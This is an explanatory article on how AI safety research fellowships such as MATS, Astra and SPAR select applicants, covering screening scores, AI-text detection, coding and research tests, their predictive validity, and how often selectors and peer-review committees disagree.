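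The form also measured interest in AI safety more directly. One question scored how closely an applicant's priorities among AI risks matched MATS's own. According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 3.8 percent of applicants in the lowest-matching fifth and 15.1 percent of those in the highest. The number of kinds of AI safety activity an applicant had taken part in barely predicted ranking (AUC 0.53), and years of involvement predicted it only a little (0.60). MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* combined each of these measures with the composite, and none clearly improved on the composite alone. A longer list of courses therefore seems unlikely to help an applicant much.

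### Text that looked AI-written

MATS ran applicants' written answers through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text. In MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*, 772 of 2,104 applicants (37 percent) had at least one answer that the detector rated as almost certainly AI-written. The share of answers rated this way ranged from 7 percent for one set of writing samples to about half for the technical governance answers.

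The broadest comparison uses applicants' explanations of their priorities among AI risks. Mentors ranked 5.1 percent of the 430 people whose explanation the detector flagged and 9.7 percent of the 1,546 it rated as human. The flagged group also had lower composite scores, averaging 1.47 against 1.69. It's unclear from the records whether graders marked these answers down for sounding artificial or whether the people who relied on a chatbot had less to say. The link between flagged answers and worse results was weaker among empirical applicants who reached mentors.

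The analyst warns that the detector may wrongly flag people who write in a second language and use AI only to correct their English. Pangram flagged none of the 495 human-written passages in a test by Epoch AI, a research group. A false alarm on purely human writing is therefore improbable, but the result is less reassuring for an applicant who drafts an answer alone and then asks a chatbot to polish it, because the finished text is no longer purely human.

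MATS's *Frequently asked questions* now forbids using language models to write any part of an application unless a particular test or form allows it. MATS monitors for this and may disqualify people who break the rule. The rule is sensible, even though MATS has used a language model to grade essays. If a chatbot writes the answers, the program learns very little about the applicant, and the applicant learns very little from the result.

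### What a rejection at this stage can tell an applicant

The 212 people who failed the minimum standard got the clearest message, which was that their forms didn't show a background close to what MATS wanted. In *Applying to MATS*, the program describes its ideal applicant as having research experience, generally at postgraduate level, and knowledge of the field equivalent to what an introductory course from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, teaches. It also encourages people who don't meet all of this to apply.

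Someone on the empirical track who met the minimum but fell below the composite cut learned only that their file, given a language model's marks and the weights MATS had chosen, fell outside roughly the top 600 of that season's 1,683 empirical applicants. That is real evidence about the strength of their record on paper, but much weaker evidence about their ability to do research. It shows almost nothing about their ideas, because the rubric mostly rewarded things they had already done.

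Self-taught applicants are at a particular disadvantage here because much of their work leaves no trace on a résumé. Someone who spent three months reproducing published experiments at home but writes only "familiar with interpretability methods" will probably be scored at the lowest of the three levels. A sentence naming the experiment, the result and where to find the code might have earned "applied". MATS advises applicants to publish blog posts and share findings. Before deciding that they aren't good enough, rejected applicants can reread the application and check what a stranger could have learned from it, since a rejection is weak evidence about work the application left out.

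The rejection may also reflect the choice of streams. An applicant with a distant background can't tell whether the same application would have passed in streams closer to their experience.

### Changes in later rounds

For autumn 2026, MATS changed the process so that applicants first chose among seven broad tracks and picked streams only after advancing. The analyst had recommended making early stream choices optional because many applicants ended up in streams they hadn't initially chosen. The change means MATS can no longer calculate relevance from an applicant's chosen streams at the first stage, though it could still compare a résumé with a whole track.

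In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, an applicant who got into that cohort thought the opening form was mainly a basic filter. The applicant's research was in automated planning and mathematics, and their résumé showed no machine-learning experience. The summer round's formula would probably have discounted that record.

MATS asked winter 2027 applicants to write two answers of 200 to 600 words, take a 20-minute reasoning test and, on some tracks, answer one to three further questions. It contacts referees for only some of the applicants who pass the first stage. It doesn't appear to have published the scoring formula for either round or said whether it adopted the hard floor.

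As a result, the summer 2026 figures are only a rough guide for anyone applying to the summer 2027 cohort, which opens for applications on 17 December. Empirical applicants now take assessments before they choose streams, so an applicant MATS rejects before the mentors' stage may have had a weak written application or just done badly on a test that day, and these call for different responses.

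## Coding tests, take-home tasks and research tests

Applicants describe what they have done before on the form, whereas in a test they do new work. Tests should suit self-taught applicants, because everyone gets the same task and the mark doesn't depend on a degree or a well-connected referee. But a mark is useful to the applicant only if the test is reliable and valid, and the MATS records are again the main evidence on both points.

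### The tests and what applicants see

| Test | Used by | Time | What it samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed coding test | MATS, Astra, LASR Labs | About 1.5 to 2 hours | Writing correct code quickly (at LASR Labs, machine-learning knowledge too) |
| Research-judgment test | MATS | About 1.5 hours | Weighing explanations and deciding what to check next |
| Engineering take-home | A MATS stream that Anthropic and OpenAI run jointly | 5 hours | A longer stretch of research engineering |
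| Research assessment | Astra's empirical track | 5 hours | Planning, running and presenting a small study |
| Research task on a problem the applicant picks | One MATS stream on how AI models work internally | About 12 hours, at most 20 | Most of a research project, including the choice of question |

The longer tests are closer to the job. The blogger who applied to seven programs in one season reports that Astra gives applicants a topic and five hours to form hypotheses, run experiments and prepare a 30-minute presentation. A timed coding test covers only part of that work. MATS has lengthened its test, giving empirical applicants for winter 2027 a coding assessment of three to five hours.

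Applicants learn little about how they did. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, an applicant to the autumn 2026 cohort knew their coding score, 435 out of 600, but never learned their research-judgment score. The blogger knew their coding scores for MATS and LASR Labs, but mentions no mark for Astra's assessment or any take-home. Unless a program sends personal comments, applicants have to infer from the next email how they did on tests with no reported score.

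Programs also share some results. Astra accepted applicants' existing MATS coding scores, so one poor score could count against the same person twice. Two rejections based partly on the same score are weaker evidence than two independent rejections.

### The coding test in three MATS cohorts

MATS used the same CodeSignal test for cohorts 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0, so the scores are comparable. The analyst checked whether scores predicted admission and the ratings mentors later gave the people they supervised.

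| Cohort | Applicants with a score | Admitted | AUC for admission (95% range) | Fellows with a score and a rating | Rank correlation with mentors' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 499 | 60 | 0.71 (0.63 to 0.78) | 57 | −0.11 |
| 8.0 | 894 | 72 | 0.70 (0.63 to 0.76) | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9.0 | 924 | 117 | 0.78 (0.74 to 0.82) | 71 | +0.02 |

The test predicted admission fairly well in all three cohorts, but fellows' scores were almost unrelated to how mentors later rated them. The link with admission is probably slightly overstated, because the analyst scored anyone flagged for cheating as zero, and MATS was unlikely to admit those people anyway.

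Mentors rated fellows on four qualities: skill in the subject, carrying out research, knowledge of AI safety, and commitment to the program's mission. Carrying out research is the closest of these to coding, and its correlations with the test were −0.09, −0.08 and −0.04. Fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower ratings for commitment in every cohort (correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14), although the analyst describes all the correlations as small and inconsistent.

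The blogger's experience fits the weak results. They scored 600 out of 600, and MATS rejected them. They knew people who got in with 500 or even 480, and wrote that most people with perfect scores don't get in. The blogger estimated that the average MATS applicant scored about 540. If that is right, the test was easy enough for many applicants to score near the maximum, where it could not distinguish good programmers from excellent ones.

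For summer 2026, MATS switched to a custom version of the test. Among 676 empirical applicants who had reached the mentors, MATS found that the coding score had an AUC of 0.61 for predicting whether an applicant was ranked. Adding the coding score to the composite score raised the AUC only from 0.68 to 0.69. The analyst recommended dropping the coding test or giving it less weight. MATS kept a coding test in both later rounds, though the autumn one was a different kind with a built-in AI assistant. Nobody appears to have published figures on whether the newer tests predict anything better.

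### How much range restriction can explain

Range restriction is the obvious possible explanation, since MATS has ratings only for people it admitted. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) calculated how much selection narrows the spread of scores. If an employer hires the top half of applicants on a test score alone, the spread among those hired falls to 60 percent of what it was, and the measured correlation must be raised by two-thirds to correct for this. If the employer chooses people on other grounds that are only moderately related to the test, the spread usually stays above 90 percent of what it was, and the correction is under a tenth.

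MATS falls between these cases because mentors could consider the score but clearly weighed other things too. Even the larger correction, an increase of two-thirds, would leave +0.02 below +0.05 and make the two negative figures more negative.

Selection can also hide the relationship between coding skill and ratings. Someone with a poor coding score gets in only if something else about them is outstanding, perhaps a publication or a very good research idea, while someone with a perfect score can get in with less of everything else. Among the people admitted, weak coders therefore tend to have other strengths, which raise their ratings and make coding skill look unimportant. This process would produce the negative correlations with commitment, although they don't prove that it happened.

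A standard formula gives a rough idea of the size of the effect:

correlation among those admitted = (r − k × a × b) / √((1 − k × a²) × (1 − k × b²))

r is the correlation between test scores and ratings that MATS would find if it admitted everyone, a is how closely test scores follow the admission decision, and b is how well that decision predicts ratings. The value of k depends on the share admitted and is about 0.82 when 12 percent get in. Setting a at 0.45 reproduces an AUC of about 0.74, in the middle of the three cohorts' values. Nobody knows b, so the 0.4 in this table is an assumption.

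| Correlation if everyone were admitted | Correlation expected among fellows |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | −0.17 |
| 0.1 | −0.06 |
| 0.2 | +0.06 |
| 0.3 | +0.18 |

Pooling the three cohorts gives a correlation of about −0.09, with a 95 percent range of roughly −0.23 to +0.06. Selection could therefore be hiding a true correlation of up to about 0.2, or about 0.27 if b were as high as 0.6, but probably not a strong one. Across all applicants, the coding test may be a weak predictor of research performance, although the raw figures suggest it is useless.

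A low coding score gives a self-taught applicant a reason to practise coding, but any score, low or perfect, is weak evidence of how well they would do at research.

### The research-judgment test

In summer 2026 MATS added a test of "research taste", meaning judgment about which ideas are worth pursuing and which evidence to trust. Each stream decided whether to use it. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, 393 of the 791 empirical applicants who reached the mentors took it. Graders gave each test-taker a score and a tier.

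| Tier | Applicants | Average score | Invited to a further test or interview, or ranked | Ranked by at least one stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 76% | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 62% | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 55% | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 42% | 12% |
| Flagged for misuse of AI | 24 | 64.2 | 42% | 12% |

The share of applicants whom mentors ranked falls steadily from the top tier to the bottom, but the AUC was only 0.63, about the same as the composite score's 0.62 for the same people. The AUC was this low despite the steady fall because most applicants were in the middle tiers. Of the 103 people whom mentors ranked, 68 came from the two middle tiers, and no mentor ranked 29 of the 55 people in the top tier.

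The test seems to measure something the written application doesn't. Its rank correlation with the composite was only 0.03, and combining the two raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.67, although a gain that small could be chance. An applicant with a modest résumé can therefore do well on this test, which should interest self-taught applicants because they usually lose points on the résumé.

These figures don't show that the test measures research ability. Mentors could see the results, so part of the link between results and rankings may come from mentors trusting the tiers. Comparing applicants' scores with their later ratings as fellows would be a better check, but the summer 2026 cohort had no ratings yet. For now, a high mark means that the graders rated the applicant's work highly and that mentors tended to agree.

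MATS also gave a writing test to 82 applicants, mostly on the policy and governance tracks. In the table in MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships*, the 16 applicants who were ranked and the 66 who weren't had the same average score (3.2) and median (3.5), although the text says ranked applicants scored visibly higher. Mentors may have given more weight to what the answers argued than to the overall mark.

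### The five-hour take-home

Anthropic and OpenAI designed the take-home for their joint stream without using MATS's rubrics. They sent it to around 100 applicants who had reached the mentors, and 87 completed it. MATS used the results to check whether its scores agreed with an outside judgment of engineering skill.

Other scores barely predicted results on the take-home. The composite's rank correlation with the take-home was +0.05, with a 95 percent range of −0.17 to +0.26. The CodeSignal score (+0.15) and the application's mark for software engineering did slightly better, but neither correlation is clearly different from zero. Applicants with high marks for mathematics tended to land in the lower half on the take-home, but this may be a fluke because the analyst made 14 such comparisons on a small group.

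Range restriction is a more plausible explanation here than it was for the coding test, because the stream had selected these people as promising. Even so, two tests of programming ability ranked a group of capable people quite differently. Someone who does badly on one shouldn't assume they would do badly on the other.

The six people who got an offer from the stream averaged 31.8 on the take-home, against 22.2 for the 80 it rejected afterwards. But 29 percent of those 80 appeared on at least one stream's list, and most of those lists presumably belonged to other streams, so a good number of the people who failed the take-home still had other routes into the program.

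### What work samples predict in other jobs

Psychologists have for decades compared work tests, which they call work samples, with other ways of choosing staff. For many years the standard estimate of their correlation with job performance was 0.54, the highest of any common method. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) put it at 0.33 in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*.

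| Method | Earlier estimate (1998) | Estimate by Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work samples | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Tests of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The drop comes mainly from how earlier reviewers had corrected for range restriction. In about four-fifths of the underlying studies, employers tested existing staff, whom they had hired by other means. The range of these employees' scores is only slightly narrower than that of applicants' scores, but the reviewers applied the large corrections suited to studies of applicants, which inflated the results.

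Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call the revised ranking "flawed and misleading" because differences between methods may reflect different amounts of uncorrected range restriction. Sackett's team has replied that it favours correction wherever researchers have enough information to do it properly. The critics have a point about the order of the methods, since these differences in restriction could easily produce the gap of a few hundredths between work samples and mental ability tests. The dispute matters less to someone who has just taken a test. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, 61 percent of people in the top half on a test with a validity of 0.33 will be in the top half on the job. The share would be 68 percent at a validity of 0.54 and 50 percent for a useless test.

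The MATS coding test seems to have predicted performance less well than a typical work sample does. The 0.33 for work samples includes a correction for unreliability in supervisors' ratings. Without that correction it would be about 0.26 to 0.30, which the formula above converts to +0.13 to +0.17 among people already admitted. MATS found −0.09. A short coding exercise probably resembles an alignment researcher's work less than a typical work sample resembles the job it tests for.

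Sackett and colleagues also note that work samples don't generally suit entry-level jobs in which people learn the skills after they are hired. Research programs are partly training, so a work test may undervalue someone who would learn fast. But they also note that people can improve at work samples through study and practice more readily than they can change their general mental ability. A poor work-test result is therefore one of the easier weaknesses in an application to fix.

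### AI models and the rules on using them

Capable AI models have made it harder to tell whether a test measured the applicant's skill or the model's. The best-documented case is in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* by Tristan Hume, a lead on the Anthropic team that makes the company's software run faster. Hume designed a take-home test that over 1,000 job candidates have completed since early 2024, with AI use allowed. By May 2025, more than half of them would have done better by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4 then beat almost every human result within the four-hour limit.

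Hume rebuilt the test around the point where that model began to struggle, and cut the time limit to two hours. The new version worked for several months. Then a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour. After two hours it had matched the best result any human had achieved within the limit, and that person had relied heavily on an earlier Claude.

Hume decided against banning AI, partly because a ban is hard to enforce and partly because engineers use AI at work. Requiring candidates to beat the model by a wide margin looked no better, because people spend about half of the two hours understanding the problem, and the model would be far ahead by then. Hume eventually replaced the test with deliberately odd puzzles, unlike anything the model was likely to have seen in training. Early scores match the quality of candidates' past work well, but Hume regrets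 losing the realism of the original. Newer models may solve these puzzles too, because Anthropic has released several stronger ones since.

This creates a problem for work tests in general. Hiring researchers value them because they resemble the job, but the tasks that most resemble the job are the ones AI models do best. A test made strange to keep AI out loses some of the resemblance that made it a good predictor.

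AI misuse is a concern on research tests too. The 24 people whom MATS flagged for it on the research-judgment test averaged 64.2, almost the same as the top tier's 64.4. If the graders missed as many people as they caught, and everyone they missed scored well enough for the top tier, the missed people would make up more than two-fifths of it. Nobody knows whether that happened, but an honest applicant in the second tier may have been competing with some people who misused AI.

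Programs have responded with different rules. MATS generally bans AI but lets individual tests make exceptions. The older CodeSignal test banned AI but was unsupervised. The coding test for autumn 2026 had a built-in AI assistant, which gave everyone the same help, though the applicant who scored 435 found the assistant "frustratingly stupid". In 2025, the MATS stream that sets a 12-hour research task strongly recommended using AI for both code and writing, on the grounds that researchers do so anyway. Its mentor still promised to reject write-ups that read like careless machine text.

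The same score can mean different things depending on a test's AI rules and whether applicants follow them. If AI is banned and everyone complies, the score reflects the applicant's own skill. If AI is allowed, the score also depends on which tools the applicant can pay for and how well they direct them, which is a useful but different skill. If some applicants ignore a ban, honest applicants look weaker compared with the others than they are.

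### Bad conditions

Test results can depend on things other than skill. One MATS fellow, who had been rejected by several programs before getting in, described repeated failures of proctoring software, which watches candidates through their camera and screen during a test. One session ended without explanation partway through a timed assessment, and the fellow could submit the application only because a separate screen recording proved what had happened. Another time, the software rejected the fellow's home internet connection, so the fellow took a three-hour test on mobile data. The provider was slow to help, and the test timer kept running during the wait.

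The fellow suggests that programs let candidates repeat a practice session on the same software as often as they like. Programs could do this cheaply. Until they do, recording the screen is a sensible precaution if the rules permit it.

Deadlines add to the noise, because an applicant who takes a coding test late at night after finishing the essays will get a score that partly reflects tiredness. Programs tend to set their deadlines close together, and the same fellow found a week enough for one program's second round but far too short for several. This is hardest on people with full-time jobs, including many self-taught applicants. The autumn 2026 applicant had about a week to take two tests and write 14 answers for nine streams, and the answers alone took 20 to 25 hours.

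No program appears to have published how much a person's score changes when they take the same kind of test twice, but comparing the two halves of MATS's research-judgment test is a partial substitute. The halves had a rank correlation of 0.64, from which a standard formula gives a reliability of about 0.78 for the whole test, where 1 would mean no random error. Given the spread of scores, the typical error would be about four points either way. The average gap between "meets" and "near" expectations was about seven points, so an applicant close to a boundary could land on either side of it by luck. The true error is probably larger, because this calculation misses anything that lowers both halves together, such as a bad night or a broken connection.

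### Using a test as a measurement

Applicants can learn more from a test than the program tells them if they write down a prediction straight after finishing, such as "I expect about 500 out of 600" or "I think I beat two-thirds of the people who took this". If the program sends a score, they can compare it with the prediction to see how well they judged their own performance. A single wrong prediction could be luck, but five wrong in the same direction would mean that the applicant habitually rates themselves too high or too low.

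Applicants should also record how long the work took, including reading time, and note any interruptions and the AI tools they used. People often overrun without counting the extra time. Many candidates who took Hume's original four-hour test kept working past the limit because they were enjoying it. An answer that took nine hours may be good evidence of persistence, but it is weak evidence of how the applicant would have compared with people who stopped at five.

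Finally, applicants should keep a private copy of their answer if the program allows it. A research proposal is hard to judge at first and easier a year later, when other people may have published work on the same question. Applicants can then check which experiment those researchers ran first, whether they ruled out an explanation the proposal had missed, and whether the predicted result appeared. This works better than asking whether the idea became a paper, since good questions often go unstudied and weak ones sometimes get published.

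Engineering tasks are easier to check, because a program's speed can be measured. Anthropic has published Hume's original take-home for anyone to try, and scores it by how few steps a simulated chip needs. The best humans reached about 1,790 steps within two hours. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 1,487 after eleven and a half hours, and Anthropic invited anyone who beat that to get in touch. A self-taught engineer could set a two-hour timer, turn off all AI tools and compare the result with 1,790.

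Hume gives the top human result but not the typical one, so someone who finishes well short of 1,790 can't tell whether they are average or poor. The best scores came from people applying for specialised jobs, and plenty of good alignment researchers would do badly on this task. The task is useful because applicants can take it under known conditions, without a deadline, a camera or a place at stake. To measure progress six months later, they would need a similar new task, because repeating this one would mostly test their memory.

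## How mentors choose and how often selectors disagree

Applicants who pass the screen and the tests reach the mentors. In summer 2026, MATS mentors read each applicant's answers to the questions for their stream, along with the résumé, references and test results, and some set a further test or held interviews. The mentors in each stream then gave MATS a ranked list of the applicants they wanted, and MATS made offers to those near the top.

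The order in which mentors list applicants matters because a stream has few places. If a stream has two places and its mentors list eight people, the third person gets in only if one of the top two declines or joins another stream. Popular streams can be very selective. The reviewers for the joint Anthropic and OpenAI stream considered about 600 applicants, sent around 100 of them the five-hour take-home, and listed six.

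Applicants ranked the streams as well. According to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, 108 people accepted an offer. Forty of them (37 percent) joined their first choice, and 66 (61 percent) joined one of their top three. Eighteen joined a stream that wasn't on their list, often because they hadn't submitted one. The remaining 50 joined a stream they had ranked second or lower, presumably because a stream they preferred had not selected them.

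SPAR and AI Safety Camp leave the choice to each mentor or project lead, so a decision at either program reflects the opinion of one or a few people about one project. In fall 2025 the blogger yeedrag applied to five SPAR projects and had two half-hour interviews, each about the project and yeedrag's written answers for it.

### Why selectors differ

Two selectors can reach different decisions about the same applicant because they have different needs or standards, because of chance on the day, or because of a clerical error.

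Disagreement between mentors is easiest to justify when they need different things. Some SPAR mentors want an economist or a lawyer, and others want someone who has fine-tuned models. They should disagree about the same applicant even if they all judge that person perfectly.

Mentors who want the same kind of person can still disagree because they apply different standards. One may reject a proposal because its experiment lacks a proper control, while another forgives the flaw because the question is new. Stafford's *Distributed Peer Review* discusses a trial at the Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, in which grant applicants scored one another's proposals. The researchers found that no number of extra scores would have produced a stable ranking. Stafford guesses that the reviewers were judging by different criteria, so averaging their scores could not bring them closer to one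 right answer.

Some selectors are also harsher than others. This matters little when mentors rank applicants, because a mentor who marks everyone down still puts them in the same order. It matters more at SPAR, where a strict mentor may take nobody.

The same person can judge the same application differently on another day. Schmaling and Gallo (2024), in *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, had 83 experienced grant reviewers score short summaries of invented proposals twice, two weeks apart. The average reliability of the repeated scores was 0.52 for a summary of an outstanding proposal and between 0.31 and 0.47 for summaries that mentioned weaknesses. The second scoring form used adjectives instead of numbers, which may have lowered these figures, and the groups for the weaker proposals had only 26 to 30 reviewers each. But a mentor who reads many applications over several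 evenings is probably no more consistent.

Luck also affects interviews. In an Astra interview, yeedrag had about seven minutes for a technical problem and didn't finish it. The interviewer then asked about a research idea from yeedrag's application that yeedrag hadn't thought about for a while. Yeedrag came away feeling "horrible" and then got an offer. A question about an idea yeedrag had thought about more recently would have given the interviewer a different impression.

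Clerical errors are rarer, or at least applicants rarely find out about them. In fall 2025 yeedrag received an email saying that every SPAR project had rejected the application. The two mentors who had interviewed yeedrag then asked whether yeedrag had got in, and were surprised by the answer. They had apparently misunderstood how the selection worked. Yeedrag contacted the organisers and joined the program. The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, a research group at Berkeley, accidentally invited every applicant for its 2026 internship to the second stage, then sent rejections to the unsuccessful ones an hour later.

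An applicant who gets a one-line rejection can't tell which of these causes led to it. The SPAR error became known only because two mentors made the effort to write.

### How much MATS streams disagreed

No AI safety program appears to have had two selectors with the same needs judge the same applicants separately, so the evidence from MATS on how often selectors disagree is indirect.

The joint Anthropic and OpenAI stream ranked only the six people it made offers to, so the mentors who ranked 29 percent of its 80 rejected test-takers, about 23 people, must have been in other streams. Only 19 percent of all empirical applicants who reached mentors were ranked. The 80 probably did better because they were already a selected group. MATS gives their average composite score as 2.72, compared with 2.46 for everyone at that stage.

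The mentors' lists also overlapped little. Applicants tried for about ten streams each, and the mentors' 257 rankings went to only 189 people, so the average ranked applicant was on 1.4 lists. If mentors had picked names at random from their applicants, the same number of rankings would have covered roughly 220 people. The streams therefore agreed only slightly more than chance would produce, and most of the streams that a typical successful applicant tried for did not list them. Mentors' different needs must explain a good part of this, as must the shortness of the lists, since a mentor with twenty good applicants may name only five.

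MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares mentors' rankings of people with those people's composite scores. Across 25 streams, the rank correlation ranged from −0.60 to +0.88, with a median of +0.20. Seven streams had a negative correlation, meaning that their mentors tended to rank lower-scoring people higher. The analyst suggests talking to those mentors to find out whether they see something the score leaves out.

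The figures are too noisy to support that conclusion. Each stream listed only 5 to 24 people, and half listed seven or fewer. Shuffling five names at random gives correlations with a standard deviation of 0.5, so values of −0.6 or +0.6 are not unusual. Given the lengths of the 25 lists, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.41 between streams, and the actual one is about 0.42. The differences between streams could therefore all be due to chance, with every stream's order having the same weak relationship to the composite.

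Range restriction matters here too, since mentors had already decided they wanted everyone on their lists. The figures do support the conclusion that the composite is a poor predictor of how a mentor will order a shortlist.

A smaller case involves a mentor who runs a separate selection process. MATS's central screen cut 14 people this mentor had trained, and MATS found that streams later ranked eight of them (57 percent). The screen passed another nine of the mentor's trainees, and streams ranked five (56 percent). Streams ranked the two groups at nearly the same rate, although the first averaged 2.12 on the composite and the second 2.87.

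Most of the eight probably got onto a list through the mentor's own process, so the person who had chosen to train them had, in effect, chosen them again. Their selection therefore doesn't prove that the screen rejected good researchers. The analyst considers the screen right by its own criteria, since the 14 did score below the line. The mentor and the composite select for different things, and these numbers don't show which is better at finding researchers.

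### Two applicants with mixed results

yeedrag spent 22 hours applying to MATS. The application led to one work test, set by a mentor whose stream yeedrag hadn't even applied to, and no offer. MARS also turned yeedrag down, in its second round. In the same season yeedrag got an offer from Astra after 17.5 hours of work and one from ERA after 3.5. LASR Labs offered a final interview, which yeedrag declined after accepting Astra's place.

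MATS and Astra received the same references and perfect coding score for yeedrag, so those can't explain why one program rejected yeedrag and the other didn't. But Astra's selectors had more information, including a five-hour research assessment and an interview. The MARS rejection is easier to explain, because none of the program's projects interested yeedrag, and the answers may have shown it.

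The MATS fellow who had trouble with proctoring software had almost the opposite experience. They decided one July to move into AI safety full time and applied to seven programs, including MATS, Astra, ERA, MARS, SPAR and Pivotal. Several rejected them before MATS made an offer in mid-November, and they gave up a job and a flat in South Africa to accept it. By the end of the program, the fellow and a co-author had given the first spotlight talk at the cohort's symposium and submitted a paper to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

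The two people applied to five of the same programs, apparently in the same season, and MATS rejected one and accepted the other. The fellow doesn't say which programs sent the rejections, so it's unclear whether any of them preferred yeedrag. Neither story shows that persistence always works, because people who eventually get in somewhere are much more likely to write about their applications than people whom every program rejected. The stories show that capable applicants get mixed results, but not how often.

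### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS has twice tested how often two committees disagree about the same papers, which the safety programs haven't done with their applicants. In 2014 its program chairs picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submitted papers at random and sent each one to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results for the 166 papers that completed the process. Both committees accepted 22 papers and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 26 percent. Each committee accepted about 44 papers, and the other committee rejected about half of them.

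The chairs also estimated where the differences came from by dividing each reviewer's score into three parts:

score = quality all reviewers see in the paper + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper

The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Leniency varied least, and the chairs could adjust for it. About half of the remaining variance came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper didn't share. In a simulation with this much subjectivity and three reviewers per paper, the second committee accepted about 63 percent of the first committee's choices. The real figure was about 50 percent, but the experiment was small enough that the difference could be due to chance.

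The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees split on 203 of them, or 23.0 percent. Two committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have split on 35.1 percent. The second committee rejected 50.6 percent of the papers that the first accepted, and accepted 14.9 percent of those that the first rejected, whichever committee is counted as first. Rejections were more repeatable than acceptances mainly because both committees rejected most papers.

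The chairs then calculated what would have happened with a stricter or looser threshold. The last column of the table below shows what random choice would give.

| Papers counted as accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | If both chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those chosen for talks or special mention | 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| All accepted papers except borderline ones | 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
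| All accepted papers | 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Accepted papers and borderline rejections | 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

The two committees agreed clearly more often than expected by chance at the usual acceptance rate, but only slightly more often at a rate of 3.1 percent. One committee chose 29 papers for talks or special mention and the other chose 25, with only three papers on both lists. The sample is small, and the chairs also considered how widely a paper would appeal, which may be more subjective than its quality.

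Not all of the splits were serious disagreements. The chairs showed the senior committee members the other committee's reviews and received responses about 99 of the 203 papers. In 48 percent of the responses, the member said the paper was borderline. In 45 percent the member stood by the original decision, and in 7 percent the member thought the other committee was right. Some splits happened because only one committee had noticed a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

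The design may have made the committees look less consistent than they were, because authors knew that their paper had two sets of reviews and some put more effort into answering the more favourable set. For 50 papers, the authors replied only to the reviews with the higher average score. Only two of those 50 papers were accepted, so the effect on the main result was probably modest.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also asked authors to predict their chances. The median author gave their paper about a 70 percent chance of acceptance, but about 26 percent of papers were accepted. Even co-authors, who know their joint work thoroughly, disagreed about which of their papers was better around a third of the time.

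### Agreement among grant reviewers

Grant applications resemble fellowship applications more than finished papers do, because reviewers judge a plan and the person proposing it. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Averaging the three to five reviews an application typically received raised reliability to 0.50 to 0.65. Reaching 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, would take 8 to 14 reviewers per application.

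Replacing a few unusually harsh or generous reviewers would do little to reduce disagreement, because stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3.1 percent of the variation in how much people disagreed. Most of the variation came from how particular reviewers reacted to particular applications. Specialists, whom the researchers had expected to agree more, disagreed about 15 percent more than other reviewers. A mentor's expertise may therefore make their judgment better informed but not more predictable.

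Discussion can make agreement look better than it is. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, studied mock panels modelled on those of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, reviewers started at 0.08. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. Each panel had reached a shared view that other panels didn't hold. Two mentors who run a stream together may likewise end up confident about a list that another pair would not have chosen. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, studied the same kind of simulated review and concluded that the outcome appeared to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research.

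The Dutch Research Council ran a larger real-world comparison in a competition for awards of 800,000 euros. It duplicated eight panels, so extra panellists scored the same 182 applications as the regular ones. Simsek, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2024), in *Do grant proposal texts matter for funding decisions?*, found that two panellists who had both read the full proposals put a pair of applications in the same order 58.9 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. When one of them had seen only the applicants' CVs and one-paragraph summaries, the rate was 55.2 percent, and the difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance.

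Agreement on the quality of the proposal alone was 53.4 percent, and agreement on the CV was 59.7 percent. The gap is small, but it suggests that selectors agree more easily about a person's record than about their ideas. That would be bad for self-taught applicants, whose ideas are often stronger than their credentials.

Reviewers agree much more about weak applications than strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was good enough to fund for 81 to 82 percent of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35 percent of the top-scoring ones. Chance explains part of this gap, since two reviewers who each approve few applications will agree on most of the rest anyway. But *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) also reports that reviewers may be able to separate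 good proposals from flawed ones while struggling to choose among the best. If mentors are similar, they should mostly agree about who is unprepared and disagree about which of the prepared applicants deserve a place.

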